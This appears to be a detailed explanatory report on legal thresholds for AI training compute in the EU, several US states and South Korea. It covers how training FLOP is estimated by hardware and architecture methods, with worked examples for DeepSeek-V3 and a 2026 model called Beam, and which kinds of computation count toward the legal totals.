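Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its risk plan and met its publication duties, but the law does not specifically require an audit of total training compute. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, with many duties starting a year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures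 Act*.

Online copies of these laws can misstate the threshold. On the Illinois General Assembly's website, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives it as "1026", which is about the number of operations needed to multiply two 8-by-8 matrices. The intended figure is 10^26, but the web page loses the superscript.

A developer may need to know whether a law applies before it finishes training a model. The California and New York laws cover anyone who has begun training a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, so a planned total counts even if the company stops early. Illinois omits the words about intention and covers a person who starts training a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. It is less clear how that applies to an unfinished run.

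California's threshold is also harder to change than Europe's. From January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

### South Korea

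South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The threshold for "high-performance AI" is cumulative compute of at least 10^26 floating-point operations, as Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) reports from the government's notice on the decree. The other laws use "greater than" instead of "at least", which would matter only for a total of exactly 10^26.

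In South Korea, a large amount of training compute is not enough by itself to bring a system under the law. The system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The EU, by contrast, presumes that a model is highly capable if its training compute is large enough. South Korea has no revenue test, unlike the American states. Operators of covered systems must manage risks throughout the system's life.

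ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, another law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second". CSIS makes the same mistake when it explains the unit used in American bills. A speed of 10^26 FLOP/s would take about 101 billion H100s at their dense BF16 peak, roughly 5,000 times the world's total AI computing capacity by Epoch AI's estimates.

### The thresholds side by side

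The table gives the position in December 2026. The executive order is there for comparison.

| Law | Training threshold | Operations counted | Further tests | Main legal effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 | floating-point | none for the presumption, which the developer can contest | notification, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | in force; threshold unchanged by the 2026 amendments |
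| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 | integer or floating-point | foundation model; revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | published information and incident reports; risk plan for large developers | in force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10^26 | integer or floating-point | same as California | similar to California, plus a filed disclosure statement | takes effect January 2027 |
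| Illinois, SB 315 | more than 10^26 | integer or floating-point | same as California | similar to New York, plus yearly audits | takes effect January 2027; many duties from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | at least 10^26 | floating-point | cutting-edge technology; significant risk to safety and rights | risk management throughout the system's life | in force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10^26 | integer or floating-point | lower threshold of 10^23 for biological data | reports to the federal government | revoked January 2025 |

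Under these laws, exceeding a threshold triggers duties to assess risks, publish information or report to the authorities. It does not make a model illegal, and the penalties are for neglecting those duties. Penalties in New York and Illinois can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the main penalty clauses in both states apply only to large developers.

### Integer and floating-point operations

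Most large training runs use floating-point formats such as BF16 and FP8, so the European and American wordings usually give nearly the same total. The totals would differ for a developer who trained in an integer format such as INT8.

Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model and performed 95% of them in INT8. The total exceeds California's threshold of 10^26, so California's law would cover the model. On a strict reading of the EU text, only the remaining 5% would count, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, so the EU's presumption would not apply. The Commission could still designate the model, and a court might prefer an interpretation that fits the law's purpose.

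Integer arithmetic is more common when a finished model generates text, because developers often convert the model's parameters to short integers for speed. Integer operations could therefore count toward training compute through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores.

Read literally, the American wording includes the integer operations that nearly every program uses to find data in memory and to keep track of how often it has repeated a step. Nobody would think of these as part of training a model. They probably add little to the total on an AI chip, because one tensor-core instruction can perform thousands of multiplications and additions.

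Neither wording adjusts for precision, so an FP4 operation counts as much as an FP64 one, whereas TPP would give it a sixteenth of the weight. Switching from BF16 to FP8 therefore leaves an H100's TPP, the measure used in export controls, almost unchanged, but halves the time a training run at peak speed takes to reach a threshold in an AI law.

### What a calculated peak can regulate

Peak speed suits export controls because officials need to know before a sale whether a chip exceeds the limit. A chip's design determines its peak speed, the manufacturer publishes the figure, and the calculation does not depend on the buyer's plans. Regulators can extend the method to a cluster by counting its chips, if the rule specifies the number format, excludes sparsity and defines which machines belong to the cluster. Executive Order 14110 defined which machines belonged together but did not specify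 a number format or exclude sparsity. It also applied its limit to each data center separately, so a company that split its chips between two sites could have stayed below the limit at each.

A cluster's peak speed alone does not show whether anyone has used it to train a model that exceeds a legal limit on total training compute. Ten thousand H100s have a combined dense BF16 peak of about 10^19 FLOP/s, a tenth of the order's cluster limit. They would reach 10^26 FLOP in 117 days at full peak, or in about 290 days at 40% of peak. An operator might use a cluster ten times as large all year to answer users' questions, or to train dozens of small models, without training any model past 10^26 FLOP.

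Peak speed multiplied by training time gives an upper limit on the compute used in a run. A thousand H100s would need 3.2 years at their dense BF16 peak to perform 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, or 1.6 years in FP8. A company that had only those chips and trained a new model in six months could not have exceeded it. This limit is valid only if the calculation uses the fastest format available to the developer and includes every cluster that contributed to the model. For a run that could have crossed the threshold, a regulator also needs to know how long the chips ran and what share of their peak speed they achieved, or how many operations the model required.

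## How is the compute of a training run calculated?

Developers rarely count a training run's operations one by one. Instead, they estimate the total by multiplying a few figures about the chips or the model. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, calls its own figure "an estimate, not a measured total".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for calculating training compute under the EU's AI Act. The hardware method estimates it from the chips used and how long they ran, while the architecture method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. A developer may use either method, or another one, as long as it judges the result accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. Every operation counts equally, regardless of its numerical precision.

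A 30% margin is wide for a model near the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be above or below the threshold.

### The hardware method

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

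The European Commission illustrates both methods with eight unnamed models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. Model H is a language model with one billion parameters, and its developer reported 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s:

370,000 hours × 3,600 = 1.33 × 10^9 GPU-seconds

1.33 × 10^9 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 50% = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The guidelines give 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Model H. The GPU-hours come from the developer, and the peak is the H100's dense BF16 speed, but the 50% utilisation is an assumption that looks too high. By the architecture method, a model of this size would have to train on about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute. The largest training set among the eight examples is 36 trillion tokens. With that many, Model H would have used 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and its utilisation would have been 16%. The GPU-hours may also include work other than training the model.

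The hardware method is more useful when the architecture method has no simple formula. For example, the Commission estimates that Model B, an image generator, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, based on 200,000 GPU-hours on an older NVIDIA chip, the A100.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends the hardware method for regulation because it works for any training technique. The study proposes letting developers submit averages instead of a log for every chip, since some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

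### The architecture method

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues introduced the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) because they needed a quick way to compare the compute used to train many models.

The 6 is the number of operations the computer performs for each parameter when it processes one token in training. Suppose a parameter is 3 and its input, the number it multiplies, is 2.

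1. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies 3 by 2 and adds the result, 6, to a running sum. That takes two operations.
2. In the backward pass, the computer already knows how much the prediction error would change if that sum rose slightly. Say the rate is 0.5. It multiplies this by the parameter, 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and adds the result to another sum, which shows how the input affects the error. It needs this to continue back to the previous layer. That takes two more operations.
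3. It also multiplies the rate by the input, 2 × 0.5 = 1, and adds the result to the parameter's own gradient. These are the last two operations.

For whole matrices, each step is one matrix multiplication. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists the same three multiplications for each layer of this kind. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on model design, also counts two operations for each.

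The formula leaves out the adjustment of the parameters, which happens only once per batch. DeepSeek-V3's batches contained about 63 million tokens, judging by its published speed, so a few extra operations per parameter add very little to the total.

The Commission's Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats. Model G was trained on 61 billion different tokens 164 times, so the Commission uses about 10 trillion for D.

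A developer can use the formula before training begins, which matters for laws that cover planned totals. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that had 480 NVIDIA B200 GPUs for three months and aimed to train on 20 trillion tokens. The team planned a model using about 10 billion parameters per token. That run would need 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so each GPU would have to average about 320 teraflop/s for 90 days. The finished design used 12 billion parameters per token, which raises the required speed to about 390 teraflop/s.

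### When the formula fails

The formula counts only multiplications by parameters. Language models also have a step called attention, in which each token draws on the tokens before it, and there the computer multiplies numbers from different tokens by one another. The cost depends on the context length, the number of tokens the model processes together:

attention operations per token ≈ 6 × layers × width × context length

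The width is how many numbers each layer uses to represent a token in this step. Kaplan and colleagues left attention out because it is a small part of the total when the width is much larger than one-twelfth of the context length. In a standard model with a width of 5,000, attention adds about 2% to the total at a context of 1,000 tokens and doubles it at 60,000 tokens.

The European Commission repeats this condition in a footnote but compares the context length with the number of parameters instead of the model's width, probably by mistake. A model with a billion parameters would meet the footnote's condition at any context length well below 12 billion tokens, so the condition excludes almost no models.

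Developers do most of their training on shorter texts. Only about 5% of the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, used texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues calculated the model's training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed count, about 6% more. For the Swiss model trained on Alps, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the developers' own figure is 6.74 × 10^24.

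*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives DeepSeek's operation counts for four models at a context of 4,096 tokens. The table compares these counts with the formula's results. For the two DeepSeek models, the formula uses only the parameters active for each token.

| Model | Parameters used per token (billions) | 6 × P (billion FLOP per token) | DeepSeek's count (billion FLOP per token) | Difference |
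|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 | 126 | 155 | +23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 222 | 250 | +13% |
| Qwen 72B | 72 | 432 | 394 | −9% |
| Llama 405B | 405 | 2,430 | 2,448 | +1% |

Attention takes about the same amount of compute in the two DeepSeek models, but V2 uses fewer parameters per token, so omitting attention causes a larger relative error for V2. The Qwen figure is harder to explain, because including attention should make the count higher than 6 × P.

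Part of such a gap can come from the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. The table may contain many parameters, but the computer only looks up the right list and does no multiplication. At the model's output, a matrix of similar size turns the result into a prediction, which does require multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues excluded both from P, while the Commission's P is the total number of parameters. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 1.078 billion parameters with both matrices and 0.881 billion without them, so its estimated compute is 22% higher when they are included. For the largest model in the same family, including them raises the total by less than 1%.

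The number 6 can also be wrong. Image models often apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so they perform more operations per parameter. Developers sometimes freeze part of a model and train the rest. Erben and colleagues count four operations for each frozen parameter, because the computer doesn't calculate that parameter's gradient.

They also suggest lowering the 6 to as little as 0.16 for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with additions. This seems mistaken for a legal total, because they divided 6 by the saving in energy, whereas the AI Act counts operations. Removing every multiplication would still leave the additions, which are about half of the original operations.

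### Mixture of experts

The largest error comes from counting parameters that a token doesn't use. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large set of small networks, called experts, and the model selects only a few of them for each token. The others do no arithmetic for that token, so P must be the number of active parameters, as Erben and colleagues recommend.

The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for "some dense" language models, in which every token uses every parameter. For other designs, it gives only the general rule of multiplying the number of passes by the number of operations in each pass. Applying the short formula to a model that isn't dense could give a result that is wrong by a factor of 20 or more.

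The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Its training compute would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens if calculated from the active parameters, or after 600 billion if calculated from all parameters.

A model may have more than one active parameter count. A table in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists "8B/16B" activated parameters for a model with 552 billion parameters in total, so the compute estimate varies by a factor of two depending on which figure applies during training. Outsiders may not know the active count. When it is unavailable, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, uses the total number of parameters, which can make a machine look many times more efficient than it is.

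### Utilisation

Utilisation is the speed at which a run performs the operations that the model requires, divided by peak speed. Engineers usually call it model FLOPs utilisation and calculate it from the number of tokens the chips process per second:

utilisation = (tokens per second × operations per token) / peak speed

Monitoring tools report a different percentage, called "GPU utilization", which is typically the share of time the chip was running any program at all. A GPU that spends most of an hour waiting for data from memory can still show 100%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that GPU utilization can stay high while model FLOPs utilisation falls. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without specifying which of the two it means, but only model FLOPs utilisation gives a sensible total.

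Another measure includes operations that the chips repeat. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so many programs discard some and recalculate them when needed. A program that recomputes everything performs the forward pass twice and uses eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. A run at 40% of peak by this broader measure then has a model FLOPs utilisation of 30%. The Commission lets developers leave recomputation out, but a developer who starts from a hardware counter has to subtract it to do so.

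Utilisation also makes the two methods less independent than they look. If a developer calculates it with six operations per parameter, the peak speed cancels out of the hardware formula:

chips × seconds × peak × (tokens per second per chip × 6P / peak) = 6 × P × tokens

The hardware method is an independent check on the architecture method only if the utilisation figure comes from hardware counters or from experience with similar runs. Otherwise it repeats the architecture method, with the same errors. Experience gives a wide range, as Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation between 20% and 60%. They report that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two.

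### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to try both methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training, the main stage of training. That stage took 2.664 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800s. With the active parameters, the architecture method gives:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

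This is a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

The higher figure is impossible given the number of GPU-hours. They amount to 9.59 × 10^9 GPU-seconds, so each chip would have had to average 6,200 teraflop/s to reach it. The H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, has the same BF16 peak of 989 teraflop/s. Even its dense FP8 peak is less than a third of the required speed.

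With the active parameters, the average speed is 343 teraflop/s. That is 35% of the BF16 peak or 17% of the FP8 peak. Both percentages describe the same run, and either one gives the right total with its own peak:

9.59 × 10^9 × 989 × 10^12 × 35% = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

9.59 × 10^9 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 17% = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Combining the peak for one precision, FP8 or BF16, with a utilisation figure based on the other doubles or halves the result. This mistake is easy to make with DeepSeek's run because DeepSeek performed most of the matrix multiplications in FP8 but calculated utilisation from the BF16 peak. Neither peak fits the run exactly, since attention and a few other parts stayed in higher precision.

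Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of either 38.9% or 43.7%, both higher than 35%, depending on how attention is counted. The higher figure includes every pair of tokens in the context, and the lower one leaves out pairs in which a token would attend to a later one, which the model doesn't use. Their speeds of 385 and 432 teraflop/s per GPU, and their rate of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs, imply 250 billion and 280 billion operations per token. The unused half of attention therefore accounts for about 30 billion. The used half should take the same number, and subtracting it from 250 billion leaves 220 billion, almost exactly 6 × 37 billion.

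The pre-training total is 3.3, 3.7 or 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on how much of the attention computation one counts. All three figures are well below the EU threshold, so the choice makes no legal difference for this model, though it could for a model trained with three times the compute.

DeepSeek's total of 2.664 million GPU-hours is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours it gives for each trillion tokens, so the company may have calculated the total from the training speed instead of adding up logs. The close agreement between its figures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

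### Beam, a model from 2026

In November 2026, the company Reflection released Beam, a mixture-of-experts model whose parameters anyone can download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail about lost chip time than DeepSeek did. Pre-training ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, mainly in BF16. The last three rows of the table can be calculated from the others.

| Pre-training only | DeepSeek-V3 | Beam |
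|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 501.3 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| GPU-hours | 2.66 million | 3.23 million |
| Dense BF16 peak per GPU (teraflop/s) | 989 | 2,250 |
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 × total parameters × tokens (wrong) | 6.0 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Hardware method at 50% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

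Training the two models took almost the same compute because Beam has fewer active parameters but trained on more tokens. Beam's token count includes repeated data. Counting only the 13.7 trillion unique tokens would have lowered its estimate to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The assumption of 50% utilisation, which the Commission used for Model H, would put Beam over the EU threshold. The true figure was much lower. When the run was going smoothly, utilisation was 21%. It fell to 18% on average because the chips took more than half an hour to get back to full speed after each of 103 restarts. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model. The rest went to failures, restarts, repeated work and 1.7 days in which Reflection used the cluster for something else. At peak speed throughout, the GPUs would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the hardware method gives:

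2.6 × 10^25 × 18% × 77% = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 8% above the architecture method's estimate and well within the Commission's margin. A developer who instead used the 95% utilization shown by a monitoring tool would have reported 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Over the whole 21.9 days, Beam's utilisation was about 13%, below the typical range that Erben and colleagues give. The 13% is not directly comparable with DeepSeek-V3's 35%, because DeepSeek's GPU-hours may not include time lost to interruptions.

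Reflection's utilisation figures also omit attention. This made little difference in pre-training, where attention took only about 2% of the operations because most of Beam's layers look back only 512 tokens. If every layer had looked back over the full 16,384-token context, attention would have added about 22%. Reflection later trained the model on contexts of 512,000 tokens and reports a utilisation of only 7.7% for that stage, which may be partly because the formula omits a much larger amount of attention.

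Beam's reinforcement learning ran for about four weeks on some 10,500 GPUs. The published figures are not enough to estimate its compute, because Reflection's utilisation table does not include reinforcement learning.

### The parallel with LINPACK

LINPACK scores and training compute totals both rely on a formula for the number of operations. For HPL, the formula gives about 2/3 n³ operations to solve a system of n linear equations. For a training run, the architecture method gives 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Neither formula includes work that the processors repeat, such as HPL's duplicated steps or results recomputed during training.

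Utilisation in a training run corresponds to Rmax/Rpeak, the LINPACK score divided by peak speed. In both cases, the numerator is credited operations divided by time. The Earth Simulator reached 87.5% of its peak on LINPACK, while training DeepSeek-V3 reached about 35% of the chips' BF16 peak. LINPACK operators can choose a problem large enough to keep every processor busy. DeepSeek had to send tokens between machines to reach the right experts, and this communication took about as long as the arithmetic, though the chips could do much of both at once. The chips also spent about a tenth of their time waiting for work from other chips.

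A developer can calculate 6 × P × D without knowing how long the training run took, but ranking machines with the LINPACK formula also requires measuring how long each machine takes.

LINPACK also standardizes the problem, so anyone can calculate the credited operations from the size n alone. Training has no standard problem; developers choose the architecture, and the right operation count depends on which parameters are active, how attention works and which parts stay frozen. Engineers who agree on every fact about DeepSeek-V3's pre-training can still calculate totals that differ by a quarter.

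The AI laws have no equivalent of the TOP500's ban on Strassen's shortcut for multiplying matrices. A developer that used the method in training would perform fewer operations than 6 × P × D, and could argue that the lower number is the legal total. One round of Strassen's method saves at most an eighth of the operations, which is less than the error the Commission already accepts. A developer near a legal threshold gains from a count that is too low, the opposite of a supercomputer operator's incentive on LINPACK.

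## Which computation counts towards the legal total?

Besides the long pre-training run, developers of a modern model run experiments that fail, generate text for the model to learn from, have it practice on problems with scored answers, and test it for dangerous behavior. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold on "cumulative" compute. According to its preamble, this covers work meant to make the model more capable before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

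The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain more detailed rules. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The obligations for general-purpose models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

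### What the Commission includes

As a general rule, developers count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes any compute that directly updates the parameters, whether in pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The amount of compute used after pre-training varies greatly. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, while post-training accounted for roughly 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

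In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them, and generating them can take more compute than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and the training on that move took 10^11. Counting only the training updates would have left out more than 99% of the compute.

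Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. If the data is not public, the European Commission counts the forward passes that produced it, including those for samples the developer threw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

Industry objected to this rule while the guidelines were still a draft. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned statement in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls it "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute behind the synthetic portions of a dataset. The task is easier than the statement suggests because the rule also counts discarded samples, so a developer can add up the compute for its generation jobs without tracing which samples it kept. The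 objection is stronger for old or purchased datasets of unknown origin. The guidelines also don't explain how to divide the compute when one dataset trains several models.

Erben and colleagues would not count any computation used to generate reusable synthetic data. They compare such data to an ordinary dataset, which keeps its value for training other models, and they don't want to treat a company that generates data differently from one that buys it. But they acknowledge that the Act's preamble names synthetic data generation.

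When a developer combines the parameters of several models, or starts from existing parameters, the Commission includes the compute used to train them. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models that each took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the EU threshold of 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which falls below the threshold, because combining models may not create new abilities. They admit that this could let a developer hide compute by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

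The total can keep growing after a model is released. The European Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model, and expects the developer to keep tracking the compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that none of the existing thresholds address the use of finished models, so the compute used to answer users' questions does not count. But if the developer later trains the model on those answers, they become non-public synthetic data, and a literal reading of the Commission's guidelines would count the compute used to generate them.

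### What the Commission leaves out

Compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if anyone can access the data, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public material. A developer could therefore exclude the compute used to generate its own synthetic data by publishing that data.

Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, don't count either, because they measure the model without improving it. The Commission also excludes experiments whose only benefit is what people learn from them. Developers who generate 100 samples of synthetic data and keep 10 count the compute used to generate all 100, but they don't count any of it if they reject the whole batch as a failed experiment.

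Developers may leave out recomputation too. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also recommends excluding it because the extra operations save memory without making the model more capable. The brief excludes computation used for discarded versions of a model as well.

The most debatable exclusions concern other models that help with training. In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of a parent model, which is often larger. In reinforcement learning, a reward model may score the new model's answers. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train parent and reward models but gives no reason. These exclusions are hard to reconcile with the general rule, because both kinds of model can contribute to the new model's capabilities.

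There are practical reasons to exclude the compute used to train other models that helped produce the main one. A developer that trains its model using another company's model may not know how much compute went into the other model. If twenty models were derived from the same model, its full training compute would be added to all twenty totals. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably work out how much of a helper model's training compute ends up as better data for the main model. They would still count the training of both models when the two train against each other, such as an image generator and a second network that learns to spot its fakes.

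### Equal counting at every precision

The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its number format. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same rule and argues that capabilities depend mainly on the total number of operations. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in FP32 performs only slightly better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations.

The operations differ greatly in the hardware they need. FP32 has 24 significant bits and FP4 has 2, so an FP32 multiplication combines 576 pairs of bits and an FP4 one combines 4. NVIDIA's B300 chip has a peak dense throughput six times as high in FP4 as in BF16. A cluster of B300s that could perform 4 × 10^24 FLOP in BF16 could therefore perform 2.4 × 10^25 in FP4 in the same time, at the same utilisation, and cross the EU threshold. The comparison of FP32 with FP16 is also weak evidence about FP4, where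 rounding errors are much larger. If a model needs more training in FP4 to reach the same ability, counting all operations equally overstates its capabilities.

Counting every operation equally, whatever its number format, removes the incentive to switch formats just to lower the legal total. If the law instead weighted each operation by its number of bits, as American export controls do for chips, a developer whose model needs 1.5 × 10^25 operations could switch from BF16 to FP8, halve its legal total to 7.5 × 10^24, and end up with nearly the same model. Equal counting also spares developers from keeping separate records for each format, which would be awkward when a chip multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products in 32 bits.

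Erben and colleagues support equal counting, though their energy-based figure for the BitNet design departs from it.

### The 30% margin

The Commission permits a 30% error, so an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could correspond to a true total anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold.

Under the guidelines, the duty to notify the Commission depends on the developer's estimate. A developer that estimates 1.1 × 10^25 must notify and may not subtract 30% first, even though the true total could be 7.7 × 10^24. A developer whose estimate is 9 × 10^24 does not have to notify, though it should keep monitoring its compute.

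The European Commission allows the margin partly because developers must make their first estimate before the large training run begins. It still asks for two significant figures in a notification, such as 2.3 × 10^25. With the permitted error, that figure covers the range from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25, so the second digit means little.

The 30% allowance is smaller than the average difference between two methods of estimating compute. Erben and colleagues compared the hardware and architecture methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If a developer reports the lower of two such estimates and the higher one is right, the true figure is 40% above the reported one.

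### When someone else modifies a model

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally becomes the legal provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, so its threshold is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that updates all the parameters would reach this after training on about 4.9 trillion tokens, a third of the original number.

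The European Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed limit would have covered small changes to large models and missed big changes to small ones. The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third at present. Anyone whose modification of a systemic-risk model does reach a third must notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models. Two companies that each add 30% in turn would both stay below the threshold.

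A modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute, and can't estimate it, instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for other models. The Commission generally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP. The draft guidelines had put that level at 10^22, according to the comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). If DeepSeek had published nothing from which to estimate V3's compute, the threshold for modifying it would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 33 times lower than the one based on what it did publish.

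The draft also had a rule that added the original compute to the modifier's own. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* objected that a small company could make a minor change to a model just below 10^25 FLOP and push it over the threshold. The one-third rule largely prevents this. The final text is less clear about larger modifications. A company that adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 exceeds the one-third limit. The section on modifiers doesn't mention adding the two amounts, but the rule on existing parameters suggests a total of 1.1 × 10^25.

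AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that a developer applies to an earlier model. California has no one-third rule, so a lightly modified version of a model above 10^26 operations would still be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and it is unclear whether a company that only fine-tunes the model has "used" the compute from someone else's original run.

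### One model, several totals

A hypothetical developer pre-trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. Some of this text comes from a private synthetic dataset, for which a parent model with 500 billion active parameters generated 20 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates 40 trillion tokens of answers, a reward model scores them, and the new model learns from the best 10 trillion.

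The table uses two operations per parameter for each token a model generates or takes as input, and six for each token it is trained on, as *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) does for reinforcement learning. The last two columns show whether each item counts.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 200 billion × 50 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | yes | yes |
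| Generating answers in reinforcement learning | 2 × 200 billion × 40 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 | yes | yes |
| Learning from the best answers | 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | yes | yes |
| Scoring answers with the reward model | 2 × 50 billion × 40 trillion | 0.4 × 10^25 | probably | probably |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 500 billion × 20 trillion | 2.0 × 10^25 | yes | unclear |
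| Recomputation in pre-training | 2 × 200 billion × 50 trillion | 2.0 × 10^25 | no | unclear |
| Training the parent | 6 × 500 billion × 60 trillion | 18 × 10^25 | no | probably not |

Under the EU guidelines, the total is 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP. The only doubt is whether scoring counts, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run one. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, includes the 32 GPUs that scored answers during each stage of reinforcement learning as a separate block in its EU calculation.

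Under SB 53, the items that plainly count add up to 8.8 × 10^25, below California's threshold of 10^26. Adding the synthetic data gives 1.08 × 10^26, which is above it. The law does not mention synthetic data, but its list of what the total "shall include" may not be complete, and one could argue that generating training data is part of the original training run. Adding recomputation instead would also give 1.08 × 10^26, and on a literal reading it counts, because the chips performed those operations during training. The total is 1.32 × 10^26 with every item except the parent's training included.

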